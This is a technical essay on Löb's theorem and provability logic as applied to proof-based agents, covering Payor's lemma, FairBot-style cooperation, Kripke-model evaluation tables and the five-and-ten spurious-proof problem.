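It follows that all Henkin sentences are provably equivalent to one another and to 0 = 0. Halbach and Visser compare this to the fact that every sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability, as Gödel's sentence is, is equivalent to the consistency of PA. In both cases, the equivalence determines the sentence up to provable equivalence. Arithmetic can also define truth for some restricted classes of sentences, but whether a sentence "asserting" its own truth in such a restricted sense is provable, refutable or neither depends on the details of the coding.

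The same program can illustrate Kreisel's point that the answer to Henkin's question depends on how one writes "provable". Suppose we change the window program so that it throws away any proof that it opens the window and keeps searching. Let A be the statement that this altered program opens the window. The altered program never opens the window, and PA can prove this from the code, so if PA is consistent, there is no proof of A to throw away. The altered search therefore finds proofs of exactly the same sentences as an ordinary search, even though the original program opens the window and the altered one does not.

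The example is a version of one that Henkin suggested to Kreisel, with "provable, and different from this particular sentence" in place of "provable". In his 1954 review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that such a formula expresses a different proposition, even if it is true of the same sentences. Löb's rules make the objection precise, because the altered formula violates rule 2. PA cannot prove that the two searches agree, since that would require proving that A has no proof, and hence that PA is consistent. The code of an agent built on Löb's theorem must therefore accept all and only the valid proofs, and PA must be able to verify that it does.

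### When provability provably implies truth

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □X → X only if it proves X. The same limit holds for any consistent system to which the three rules apply.

The limit applies to true statements as well as false ones. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 that a certain strengthening of Ramsey's theorem for finite sets is true but has no proof in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA cannot even prove that if it proves this strengthened theorem, then the theorem is true. An agent that reasons in PA therefore has difficulty relying on proofs it has not yet seen, whether its own or a successor's.

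Priest finds the standard account unsatisfying because every instance of □X → X is true, arguably by the meaning of "prove", and one would expect a good set of axioms for arithmetic to yield them all. Defenders of the standard view think that some instances of True(⌜X⌝) ↔ X are false, but nobody thinks this about □X → X. Priest points to systems of arithmetic that prove every instance of □X → X, along with every truth of ordinary arithmetic. These systems are based on logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything, and they also prove both Gödel's sentence and its negation. When Priest wrote, it was still unknown whether they prove Henkin's sentence.

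Modus ponens fails for material implication in these systems. This is a serious drawback for an agent, because even after proving that it acts and that acting leads to the goal, it could no longer conclude that it reaches the goal.

### Löb's theorem as a program

Type theory treats propositions as types and proofs as programs, so an implication is a function, as it was for choice rules. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, read □X as the type of source codes for programs that produce an element of X. A function of type □X → X takes such a source code and returns the element the program would produce, so it is an interpreter.

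On this reading, Löb's theorem turns the source code of an interpreter for X into an element of X. If a language in which every program halts had an interpreter for each of its own types, the theorem would produce an element of every type, including the empty one, which has none. So such a language cannot contain its own interpreter if Löb's theorem holds for it. Fω, a language in which every program halts, has a known self-interpreter, but the theorem does not apply because that interpreter has no separate syntax for types.

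Gross and colleagues build the sentence Ψ with the technique behind quines, programs that print their own source code. A quine contains a template of itself with a gap, and fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. The diagonal lemma similarly puts a formula's code into the formula. If we build Curry's sentence the same way, the program must evaluate its own description instead of just quoting it. Evaluating the description requires evaluating it again, so the program never halts.

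This also shows how Löb's theorem differs from (□A → A) → A. A function of type (□A → A) → A would have to turn an interpreter into an element of A, but it could only run the interpreter on inputs of its choice. Löb's construction requires the interpreter's source code, because the new program has to include that code in quoted form.

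## Three ways to write "I act because acting leads to the goal"

The specification A ↔ (A → B) fails because it would let PA prove any goal at all. A box prevents this, and there are three well-known ways to write the specification with one:

| Version | Specification | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (1) direct | A ↔ □(A → B) | I act if I can prove that acting leads to the goal |
| (2) Payor's | A ↔ □(□A → B) | I act if I can prove that the goal follows once it is provable that I act |
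| (3) short | A ↔ □B | I act if I can prove that the goal will be reached |

In all three versions, the agent does not act if the condition fails. A window program that follows the direct version searches for a proof in PA of "if this program opens its window, the room cools", and opens the window if it finds one. PA can prove A ↔ □(A → B) from the program's code.

Curry's paradox does not arise here, because assuming A yields only □(A → B), and PA has no general way to remove the box.

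All three specifications describe the same agent, though the short version hardly looks like a description of agency because its condition doesn't mention the agent's action. For example, a program that opens the window because it has proved that the room will cool seems to have its reasons backwards.

### Payor's reasons for the inner box

James Payor arrived at the version with the inner box while working on programs that read each other's code. In that setting, B is the statement that the other player cooperates, and the other player can respond only to what it can prove about A. If it cooperates whenever it proves A, then PA proves □A → B.

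In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor first tried the direct version. It works, but the agent needs a proof of A → B and starts with only □A → B. Deriving the first from the second requires showing A → □A, which means that the agent acts only if there is a proof that it acts. This fails for an agent that might also act for what Payor called "illegible" reasons, which no proof reveals. Payor thought this possibility shouldn't matter if the agent is in fact acting for a reason the other player can check.

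The gap disappears when □A → B is inside the box. The agent then has to prove □A → B, which is the other player's policy, so it finds a proof and acts. PA can verify this, so □A holds, and B follows.

Löb's theorem would also have closed the gap. Suppose we know only that the agent acts *if* □(A → B), so it may also act for other reasons. Rule 3 gives □A → □□A, and boxing both sides of □A → B gives □□A → □B. From □B we get □(A → B), and therefore A. So PA proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A. Payor wanted to avoid this kind of proof because, as he objected in the discussions of early 2023, a self-fulfilling proof of cooperation is a poor model of choosing. He wanted the agent to see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it. If the other player is checking whether □A holds, the agent controls the answer, so it can suppose that □A holds and see what follows.

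In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026), Payor described a choice as a mechanism that fires if its firing would lead to the desired outcome. The direct version is the closer translation of this. He now thought the inner box might be a hack that saves the agent from having to show that the other player can tell the mechanism has fired.

The post's author, transhumanist_atom_understander, defended the box by arguing that other players respond to proofs about an action, not to the action itself. The author thought this also applied to an agent on its own, if we picture its environment as containing an implementation of the agent that acts when it finds a proof. This is a strained way to describe a window, since an open window lets air in whether or not anyone can prove it is open.

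### Why the three versions are equivalent

Payor's choice between the first two versions doesn't affect what the agent does. If PA proves any one of the three specifications for some A and B, it also proves the other two.

Suppose that ⊢ A ↔ □(A → B). The short version follows in eight lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → □(A → B) | half of the specification |
| 2 | □(A → B) → □□(A → B) | rule 3 |
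| 3 | □□(A → B) → □A | the other half, with a box on both sides |
| 4 | A → □A | lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | A → □B | lines 1 and 4, by rule 2 |
| 6 | □B → □(A → B) | B implies A → B |
| 7 | □B → A | line 6 and the specification |
| 8 | A ↔ □B | lines 5 and 7 |

Line 4 is the fact Payor needed. If the agent acts, there is a proof of A → B. PA can verify that this proof exists, and can then prove from the agent's code that the agent acts.

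The derivation from Payor's version is almost the same. The first four lines, with □A → B in place of A → B, again give A → □A. Applying rule 3 again gives □□A, which together with □(□A → B) gives □B. Conversely, □B gives □(□A → B), which gives A.

Both derivations use □X → □□X but not Löb's theorem, which is needed to go back from the short version. Suppose that ⊢ A ↔ □B. If the agent acts, then □B holds, and □(A → B) and □(□A → B) follow easily. The hard part is to show that the agent acts whenever □(A → B) holds. Since A is equivalent to □B, □(A → B) is equivalent to □(□B → B). This implies □B by the internal form of Löb's theorem, and □B is equivalent to A. For Payor's version, □B → □□B gives A → □A, so □(□A → B) implies □(A → B), and the rest of the proof is the same.

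Erasing every box shows that the three rules alone would not be enough. The rules are still correct, though trivial. The short version becomes A ↔ B, and the direct version becomes A ↔ (A → B), which is equivalent to "A and B". The first does not imply the second, because A and B might both be false.

A later post by the same author, *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026), gives a quicker proof. It substitutes □B for A in Payor's version and checks that the result, □B ↔ □(□□B → B), is a theorem of GL, the logic of the general laws that PA can prove about □. In GL, a specification that mentions A only inside boxes has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. Since □B is a solution, A must be equivalent to □B.

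PA has to prove the specification, not just have it be true, because the derivations box both sides of it. For example, let A and B both be ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA proves A → B, and A is true, so A ↔ □(A → B) is true. But PA does not prove B, so A ↔ □B is false. An agent like this acts for a reason that is illegible in Payor's sense.

### The agent inside Löb's proof

The proof of Löb's theorem contains such an agent. When the conclusion is B, the proof uses a sentence Ψ such that ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → B). Boxing both sides gives □Ψ ↔ □(□Ψ → B), so □Ψ satisfies the direct version of the specification.

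At the end of his 2023 post, Payor used such an agent to prove Löb's theorem. Suppose ⊢ □B → B, and let A satisfy the direct version with B as its goal.

1. By the equivalence with the short version, A → □B.
2. The supposition □B → B then gives A → B.
3. PA has now proved A → B, so it also proves □(A → B), and therefore A.
4. A and A → B give B.

So if a proof of B would be enough to make B true, an agent whose goal is B acts, and B is a theorem. Payor had hoped his constructions would generalise to cases Löb's theorem doesn't cover. After writing them all down, he conceded that "maybe these are more like Löb than I thought" and offered this proof as something to think about. He later added that he did think the constructions were better founded, but could not yet explain why.

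### What the agent does

Because the versions are equivalent, we can use whichever is easiest. What the agent does depends on what PA can prove about how the action relates to the goal.

| PA proves | For the window program | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| B | the room will cool in any case | acts |
| B ↔ A | the room cools exactly when the window opens | acts |
| ¬B | the room will not cool | acts only if PA is inconsistent |
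| B ↔ ¬A | the room cools exactly when the window stays shut | acts only if PA is inconsistent |

If the room will cool in any case, PA proves B and therefore A → B, so the program opens the window even though this contributes nothing to the goal. Requiring a proof of A → B therefore still doesn't express "because". This may be harmless for a window, but an agent whose actions take a lot of effort would waste that effort whenever success was already certain.

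If the goal is impossible, the short version becomes A ↔ □⊥. As long as PA is consistent, the agent sensibly does not act, and the window stays shut. The other two versions give the same result, but their conditions for acting are stranger. Since A → ⊥ is the same as ¬A, the direct version becomes A ↔ □¬A, so the agent acts exactly when PA proves that it does not act. This makes ¬A a Gödel sentence, equivalent to its own unprovability.

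Payor's version becomes A ↔ □¬□A, so the agent acts if it can prove that there is no proof that it acts. A commenter in the 2023 discussion thought cooperating on that basis was self-destructive and asked why any agent would adopt such a policy. Payor answered that the condition is never met, because by Löb's theorem PA cannot prove that any statement is unprovable. (If PA is inconsistent, it can, because it proves everything.) He acknowledged that the construction might work only because two oddities cancel out.

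Now suppose the air outside is hotter, so that the room cools exactly when the window stays shut. Then A → B is A → ¬A, which is equivalent to ¬A, and the direct version is again A ↔ □¬A. The window stays shut and the room cools. PA cannot prove that the room cools, though, because that would amount to proving that the program doesn't open the window.

If PA is consistent, it never proves that the agent will not act, whatever the goal. Suppose PA proved ¬A. Since a false statement implies anything, PA would also prove A → B, and hence □(A → B) by rule 1. It would then prove A by the direct version, so it would be inconsistent.

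PA can carry out this argument itself. From □¬A it derives □(A → B), then A, and then □A by line 4 of the derivation above. But □A and □¬A together give □⊥. So PA proves

¬□⊥ → ¬□¬A,

meaning that if PA is consistent, it has no proof that the agent does not act. When the goal is impossible, A is equivalent to □⊥, and the formula becomes ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stated in PA. As transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Modal logic as a decision procedure for the PA provability predicate*, points out, the basic laws of provability do not yield this formula on their own, but they do if we add a Gödel sentence as a premise. Here the agent's specification, A ↔ □¬A, provides that sentence.

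We therefore need to assume that PA is consistent even to predict inaction that looks obvious. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the same author said they were surprised to need this assumption to show that an agent following Payor's version defects against a program that always defects. PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove such results.

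*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) proposes a program that doesn't act by default when PA is inconsistent. It simultaneously searches for a proof that it should cooperate and a proof that it should defect, and follows whichever it finds first. If PA is inconsistent, the result therefore depends on the order of the search. The disadvantage is that the program runs forever if neither proof exists.

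In the remaining case, the room cools exactly when the window opens. In the direct version, A → B is then already a theorem, so the agent acts. The short version becomes A ↔ □A, which makes A a Henkin sentence, and proving A takes Löb's theorem. Payor's version becomes A ↔ □(□A → A), which allows a shorter proof of A.

### Payor's lemma

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, published the argument in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023) and credited it to Payor:

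If ⊢ □(□X → X) → X, then ⊢ X.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X → (□X → X) | a true statement follows from anything |
| 2 | □X → □(□X → X) | rules 1 and 2, applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □(□X → X) → X | supposition |
| 4 | □X → X | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□X → X) | rule 1, applied to line 4 |
| 6 | X | lines 3 and 5 |

For the window program, X is A, and line 3 is one direction of A ↔ □(□A → A). Critch assumed the full equivalence when he first stated the lemma, but later noticed that the proof uses only this direction.

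Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. To get from there to X, Löb's proof has to introduce the sentence Ψ and use rule 3. Payor's proof needs neither, because it can use the supposition on line 3 a second time. The self-reference is now in X itself, since the agent's code makes line 3 provable.

The proof is shorter because the lemma assumes more. If we erase the boxes again, the hypothesis of Löb's theorem becomes X → X, which is a law of logic, so the theorem would prove every X. The hypothesis of Payor's lemma becomes (X → X) → X, which is equivalent to X, so the lemma is trivially correct. This is why the lemma also holds for many readings of □ for which Löb's theorem fails. When □ means provability in PA, however, the two results apply to exactly the same sentences despite the extra assumption, because PA proves each of □X → X and □(□X → X) → X only if it proves X.

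Critch counted about 6 lines of logic for a proof of group cooperation that uses the lemma, and about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The comparison depends on having to prove Löb's theorem first, since someone who already has it can stop at line 4 and conclude X in one step.

### Belief, reliability and trust

Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, compared the two results in November 2025 by giving the formulas everyday names. He called X "reality", □X "belief", □X → X "reliability" and □(□X → X) "trust", so trusting a belief means believing that it is reliable.

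In these terms, the internal form of Löb's theorem is that trust implies belief. Payor's lemma is that if trust provably implies reality, then there is belief. Belief always implies trust (line 2 of Payor's proof), so the two are equivalent in PA, and an agent can trust its belief in X only if it already believes X.

Demski pointed out that an agent can exploit this, though people usually take it as bad news. If X is desirable, the agent can arrange for belief in X to bring X about, and Löb's theorem then guarantees X. Payor's lemma suggests arranging for *trust* to bring X about instead.

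Demski mainly objects that Löb's theorem fails under uncertainty. Someone can be confident that her forecast of rain is accurate and still think rain unlikely, so trust in an uncertain belief should not imply the belief. Payor's lemma does not rely on that implication. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Demski had already proved a version in which □X means that the probability of X passes a fixed threshold. According to LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, the lemma was proposed as an alternative to Löb's theorem because its proof is simpler and because it might generalise to probabilities in this way.

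A commenter objected to the word "reliability" because, for an agent, □X → X is a policy of bringing X about once it believes X, which is fatalism if X is bad. The commenter suggested "hope" instead, since adopting the policy reflects a judgement that X is worth bringing about. The objection fits the program that opens its window if it proves that it will. That program satisfies □A → A, and its beliefs about the window are perfectly reliable, but it opens the window even in a snowstorm.

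### A shorter proof about the same agent

FairBot is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates. If B is the statement that the opponent cooperates, FairBot follows the short version, A ↔ □B.

In March 2026, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented Payor's version as a second kind of FairBot, the "Payorian FairBot", and argued that it was more promising. The paper assumes that a player defects and looks for a contradiction in a Kripke model, a diagram of possible worlds in which □X holds at a world if X holds at every world visible from it. The proof reaches a contradiction two worlds deep when two Payorian FairBots play each other, and four worlds deep for two original FairBots. On 1 July 2026, *How to read tableaux*, by the same author, still contrasted the "simple and intuitive" mechanism of the Payorian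 FairBot with the messy proof for the original.

The correction came on 18 July in a post titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot". A ↔ □(□A → B) and A ↔ □B are equivalent in PA, so the two programs cooperate in exactly the same matches, although the inner box made the proof simpler.

By August the author's claim was only about the proof. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) restates Payor's version in terms of betrayal. A player betrays you if it defects even though there is a proof that you cooperate. A fair player cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. If there is a proof that your opponent cooperates, there is also a proof that it doesn't betray you, so if you are fair, you cooperate. Fair players therefore never betray anyone, and a fair player who can prove that its opponent is fair will cooperate.

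With FairBot's original definition, mutual defection looks as coherent as mutual cooperation until Löb's theorem rules it out. The author found the argument from betrayal much closer to what a player might actually think. That argument still relies on Löb's theorem, because the proof that the two definitions of fairness are equivalent depends on it.

The same agent had appeared under several definitions, including an early one by Vladimir Slepnev, so *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every program that cooperates with itself and is never exploited must be FairBot. A commenter showed that the answer is yes for conditions with a single layer of boxes but no in general. The counterexample is A ↔ □□B, an agent that acts if it can prove that the goal is provable. If everything PA proves is true, this agent acts in exactly the same cases as FairBot, but other programs can prove less about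 it. Against an opponent that always defects, B is impossible, so FairBot satisfies A ↔ □⊥. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects, because ¬□⊥ is one of the axioms of PA+1. The other agent satisfies A ↔ □□⊥. To prove that this agent defects, PA+1 would have to prove ¬□□⊥, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1.

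## Calculating what the agent does

So far, we have derived each result about the agent's behaviour separately. We can get the same answers mechanically from a small table if the specification uses only A, B, □ and the ordinary connectives, and we know how B depends on A.

### The procedure

Picture worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where all the lower-numbered worlds are visible from each world. This is a simple Kripke model, so □X is true at a world if X is true at every world visible from it. Within a world, "and", "or", "not" and → work as usual. To fill in the table:

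1. At world 0, mark every □ statement true, because no world is visible from there. Use the specification to work out A, and then work out B.
2. At the next world, mark □X true if X was true at every lower world, and false otherwise. Work out A and B again.
3. Stop when two successive worlds agree on every □ statement.

The value A settles on is what the agent actually does. PA proves a statement exactly when it is true at every world.

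Take the direct version, A ↔ □(A → B), and suppose that the room cannot cool, so that B is always false.

| World | □(A → B) | A | B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | false |
| 1 | false | false | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |

At world 0, □(A → B) is true by default, so the agent acts. The room stays hot, so A → B is false there. World 0 is visible from every later world, so □(A → B) is false from world 1 on. A is therefore also false from world 1 on, and the window stays shut.

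If the room cools exactly when the window opens, B is equivalent to A, and A → B can never fail.

| World | □(A → B) | A | B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | true | true | true |

The agent acts, and PA proves both A and B, since each is true at every world.

If the room cools exactly when the window stays shut, B is equivalent to "not A".

| World | □(A → B) | A | B | A → B |
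|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | false |
| 1 | false | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | true |

B settles on true, but PA does not prove it, because B is false at world 0.

### When to stop

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that the values must settle. If □X is false at some world, then X is false at a lower world, which is also below every world further up, so □X stays false from there on. A □ statement can therefore change only once, from true to false. The values at one world also determine those at the next, so once every □ statement has the same value at two successive worlds, nothing changes again. With n boxes, the values settle by world n, according to *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital.

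It isn't enough for A to repeat. Arbital's *Modal combat* derives the specification A ↔ ¬□□A from a match between two programs:

| World | □A | □□A | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | true |

A is false at worlds 0 and 1 and true at every world from 2 upwards. The Arbital entry gives a correct formula for A, which simplifies to ¬□□⊥, but then calls it false. This looks like a mistake, since ¬□□⊥ is false only at worlds 0 and 1.

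### Why PA+1 is needed

In the table for the impossible goal, A settles on false, but ¬A is false at world 0, so PA does not prove that the agent doesn't act. World 0 is the only world where □⊥ is true, so it represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot rule out.

The extra axiom of PA+1, ¬□⊥, is false at world 0 and true everywhere else, so PA+1 proves whichever of our statements are true from world 1 upwards, including ¬A. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) continues the series. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, which is ¬□□⊥, and so on. PA+n proves exactly those of our statements that are true at world n and above, so the world where a statement's value settles determines how much consistency we have to assume. The agent with A ↔ □□B and an impossible goal acts at worlds 0 and 1, so PA+1 is too weak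 to prove that it does nothing, and we need PA+2.

The difficulty comes from how the agent decides. PA can easily prove that a program with the single instruction "keep the window shut" keeps it shut. Our agent, however, leaves the window shut because a search for a proof fails, and a consistent PA never proves that such a search fails. Barasz and colleagues make the same distinction for DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but only PA+1 proves that PA can't prove DefectBot cooperates.

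The formula □(¬□⊥ → ¬B) expresses that PA+1 proves ¬B, and it can hold where □¬B does not. This difference matters when one agent's choice depends on another's inaction. The program PrudentBot uses PA+1 to check whether its opponent would defect against DefectBot. A version proposed in the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* used only PA, but its author later found a flaw that seemed fatal. The proof assumed that PA is consistent in the real world, but it also needed PA to be consistent in the world where PrudentBot simulates its opponent.

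### Why the table gives the right answer

The three rules for □ hold in this model. Rule 1 holds because if X is true at every world, □X is too. Rule 2 holds because if X → Y and X are both true at every visible world, Y is too. Rule 3, □X → □□X, holds because any world visible from a visible world is also visible.

The internal form of Löb's theorem, □(□X → X) → □X, holds because no sequence of worlds descends forever. Suppose □X is false at some world. Then X is false at some lower world, so there is a lowest world where X is false. At that lowest world, □X is true and X is false, so □X → X is false. Therefore □(□X → X) is false at the world we started from. By contrast, □X → X fails at world 0 whenever X is false there.

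So everything that follows from these laws is true at every world. In 1971 the logician Krister Segerberg proved the harder converse, that GL, the logic built on these laws, proves every formula that is true in all Kripke models where visibility is transitive (as in rule 3) and no path from world to world goes on forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not know that GL was connected to arithmetic. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves it whatever sentences we substitute for its letters.

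A formula without letters, such as ¬□□⊥, has the same value at any two worlds whose longest downward paths have the same length, so we can evaluate it on a single row of worlds even though Kripke models may branch.

However, A is a sentence about a particular program, not a formula of this kind. The fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, provides a formula to use in its place. If every A on the right-hand side of a specification is inside a box, some formula that doesn't contain A satisfies the specification. For instance, when the goal is impossible, the table shows that A is true only at world 0, so the formula is □⊥.

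Any other solution is provably equivalent to it. *A primer on provability logic* stresses that this holds for all sentences of arithmetic, including those that GL cannot express. To prove the equivalence, suppose PA proves that A and A′ both satisfy the specification. If □(A ↔ A′) holds, we can replace A with A′ inside any box without changing its truth value, so the two right-hand sides agree, and hence A ↔ A′. PA therefore proves □(A ↔ A′) → (A ↔ A′) and, by Löb's theorem, A ↔ A′. So two programs written in different languages must act alike if PA proves that both satisfy the same specification.

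Assuming that everything PA proves is true, the settled value is the actual one. In the table for the impossible goal, A is false from world 1 on, so ¬□⊥ → ¬A is true at every world and PA proves it. PA is in fact consistent, so the agent doesn't act. If a value settles later, the same argument works with more boxes in front of ⊥.

### Which specifications qualify

A must appear on the right-hand side only inside boxes. The naive specification A ↔ (A → B) breaks this requirement, so the procedure fails at world 0, where we would need the value of A to calculate that same value. Such specifications may have no solution, as with A ↔ ¬A, or more than one, as with A ↔ A.

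If we don't know how B depends on A, we can't fill in the column for B, but Arbital gives a method that leaves B as a letter. When the whole right-hand side is a single boxed formula, we replace each A inside it with "true". This turns □(A → B) into □(true → B), which simplifies to □B, the short version of the specification. Payor's version, □(□A → B), also becomes □B. If the right-hand side combines several boxes, we work through them one at a time.

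We still have to find out whether PA proves B. We can't use GL for this if the answer depends on how air moves through a window, because GL can only express how statements and their provability are related, not numbers or quantities.

Tables for formulas without letters are short, because the number of boxes limits the number of rows. Formulas with letters can be much harder. The general problem for GL is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. *A primer on provability logic* suggests that this may not matter for agents, whose formulas are mostly short. A program that calculates how such agents act against each other was fast enough to check the examples in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

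### Assuming that the agent does not act

The proofs in *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, from March 2026, start instead from the assumption that a player does not act. If no Kripke model fits that assumption, PA proves that the player acts. When two players both follow Payor's version, the specifications are

A ↔ □(□A → B)  and  B ↔ □(□B → A).

1. Suppose A is false at a world u. Then □(□A → B) is false there, so at some world v visible from u, □A is true and B is false.
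2. The specifications hold at every world. Since B is false at v, there is a world w visible from v where □B is true and A is false.
3. But □A is true at v, so A is true at w, which is a contradiction.

The contradiction appears two worlds deep. The post interprets v as the first player's simulation of the second, and w as the simulated second player's simulation of the first. It describes this as feeling like the right depth, and compares it to imagining someone who is imagining you.

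With the short version, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, the same search never ends. If A is false at u, then B is false at some v, A is false at some w, and so on. Getting a contradiction required adding the sentence Ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem by hand, then going four worlds deep. According to *How to read tableaux*, the four-world proof was for the Henkin sentence A ↔ □A, which describes a FairBot playing against itself.

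Comparing two worlds with four exaggerates the difference, because two worlds are also enough for the Henkin sentence. Suppose that A ↔ □A and Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → A) hold at every world.

1. If Ψ is false at a world, then □Ψ is true there and A is false. Since A is false, □A is false too, so A is false at some world visible from there.
2. At that further world, Ψ and □Ψ are both true, and together they give A, which is a contradiction.
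3. Now suppose A is false at u. If Ψ is false at u, we have the contradiction one world deep. If Ψ is true at u, then □Ψ must be false, so Ψ is false at some v, and the contradiction comes one world beyond v.

Payor's version still has the advantage of not needing Ψ, but we can also avoid Ψ for the Henkin sentence by using the fact that paths in GL's models always end. If A were false anywhere, there would be a world where A is false but A is true at every world visible from it. At that world □A would be true, so A would be true too, which is a contradiction. transhumanist_atom_understander, who wrote the March post, made the related point in December 2026 that people who prove Löb's theorem in modal logic are working in a weaker system than GL, since GL already has the theorem as an axiom.

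### Which proof comes first

□X expresses only that a proof of X exists, so GL can't handle an agent that looks for two proofs and acts on whichever it finds first. J. Barkley Rosser gave the classic example of a sentence that depends on the order in which proofs are found. The Rosser sentence R is true if a search through the proofs of PA, one by one, finds a refutation of R (a proof of ¬R) before a proof of R.

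Rosser needed the order to improve on Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥. G is false at world 0, the only world visible from world 1, so □¬G is true at world 1. PA+1 rules out only world 0, so it cannot prove that G has no refutation. But PA+1 does prove that R has neither a proof nor a refutation (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026, *Incompleteness is beyond the logic of provability*).

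Solutions also need not be unique when the order of proofs matters. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay showed in 1979 that whether all Rosser sentences are provably equivalent depends on how one writes the formula for "is a proof of".

Modal logic with an added symbol for "has an earlier proof than" can express R and is still decidable. In December 2026 transhumanist_atom_understander published a program that decides a weakened version of this logic, and used brute force to find conditions for a fair player that acts on whichever proof comes first. The program worked out the results of this player's matches against an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, but ran out of time on the match between two fair players. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a lemma for that match, from which mutual cooperation follows by Löb's theorem.

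## Choosing among several actions: proofs that make themselves true

The agents so far had one action to take or leave. An agent with several actions has to compare them. The obvious extension of the direct version is to search for a proof of "A() = a → U() = u" for each action a, where A() is the agent's action and U() is the payoff. The agent then takes the action with the highest u.

Vladimir Slepnev proposed agents of this kind as a precise model of updateless decision theory (UDT), according to Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014). A UDT agent judges a policy by what follows if its own algorithm adopts that policy. Slepnev's design has a serious fault, which appears even in a trivial decision.

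### Five and ten

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its action is A(), and its payoff, U(), is the amount it takes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the agent the following program. It searches for a proof of any sentence of the form "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

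One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. But suppose the agent can search without limit, and let S be the sentence "A() = 5 → U() = 5, and A() = 10 → U() = 0".

1. Assume □S. Then the search succeeds, and the agent takes the $5.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true because its premise is false.
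4. PA can follow these steps from the two programs, so ⊢ □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ S. The agent finds a proof of such a sentence and takes the $5.

In this world S is equivalent to the statement that the agent takes the $5. Its first half is always true, and its second half is true only if the agent leaves the $10. The other sentences with x greater than y assign a payoff of 10 to the $5 bill, and they are false whichever bill the agent takes. So the agent takes the $5 exactly when PA proves that it does, which makes "A() = 5" a Henkin sentence, like the statement about the program that opens its window if it proves that it will.

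Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S a spurious proof. Every step in it is valid, so rechecking it or thinking longer won't help. The agent leaves the $10 because it has proved that the $10 would be worth nothing, and the proof is correct only because the agent leaves the $10.

### Where the order of search matters

This agent treats the two bills differently, because it takes the $5 if it finds a proof in favour of doing so and takes the $10 only by default. A fairer agent goes through the possible payoffs for each bill, records the first one it can prove, and takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff. PA proves both genuine implications, "A() = 5 → U() = 5" and "A() = 10 → U() = 10", directly from the world's code. The agent goes wrong only if it finds a spurious proof before one of these.

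Benson-Tilsen marked the steps of the argument that depend on this. Suppose the first payoff the agent tries is 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill.

1. Assume □(A() = 5).
2. Then □(A() ≠ 10), and therefore □(A() = 10 → U() = 0).
3. The agent tries 0 before 10, so it records 0 for the $10 bill.
4. It records 5 for the $5 bill, so it takes the $5.
5. PA has now proved □(A() = 5) → A() = 5, and by Löb's theorem it proves A() = 5.

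Step 3 depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs. PA must be able to show that the agent would act on the spurious proof before reaching the genuine one, so the existence of a spurious proof is not enough. If the agent tried 10 first for the $10 bill, it would always record 10, and the argument would fail at step 3.

To make the order easy to reason about, Benson-Tilsen gave the agent an oracle that answers whether PA proves a given sentence. He then showed that the choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff that the agent tries first for each action. Applied to five-and-ten, with ties going to the $10 bill, his theorem gives these choices:

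| Tried first for the $5 bill | 0 first for the $10 bill | 5 first for the $10 bill | 10 first for the $10 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| 5 | takes $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| 10 | takes $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 |

Even the correct choices can rest on spurious proofs. In the top left cell, PA proves that the agent won't take the $5, so the agent records 0 for the $5 bill, which is wrong but does no harm.

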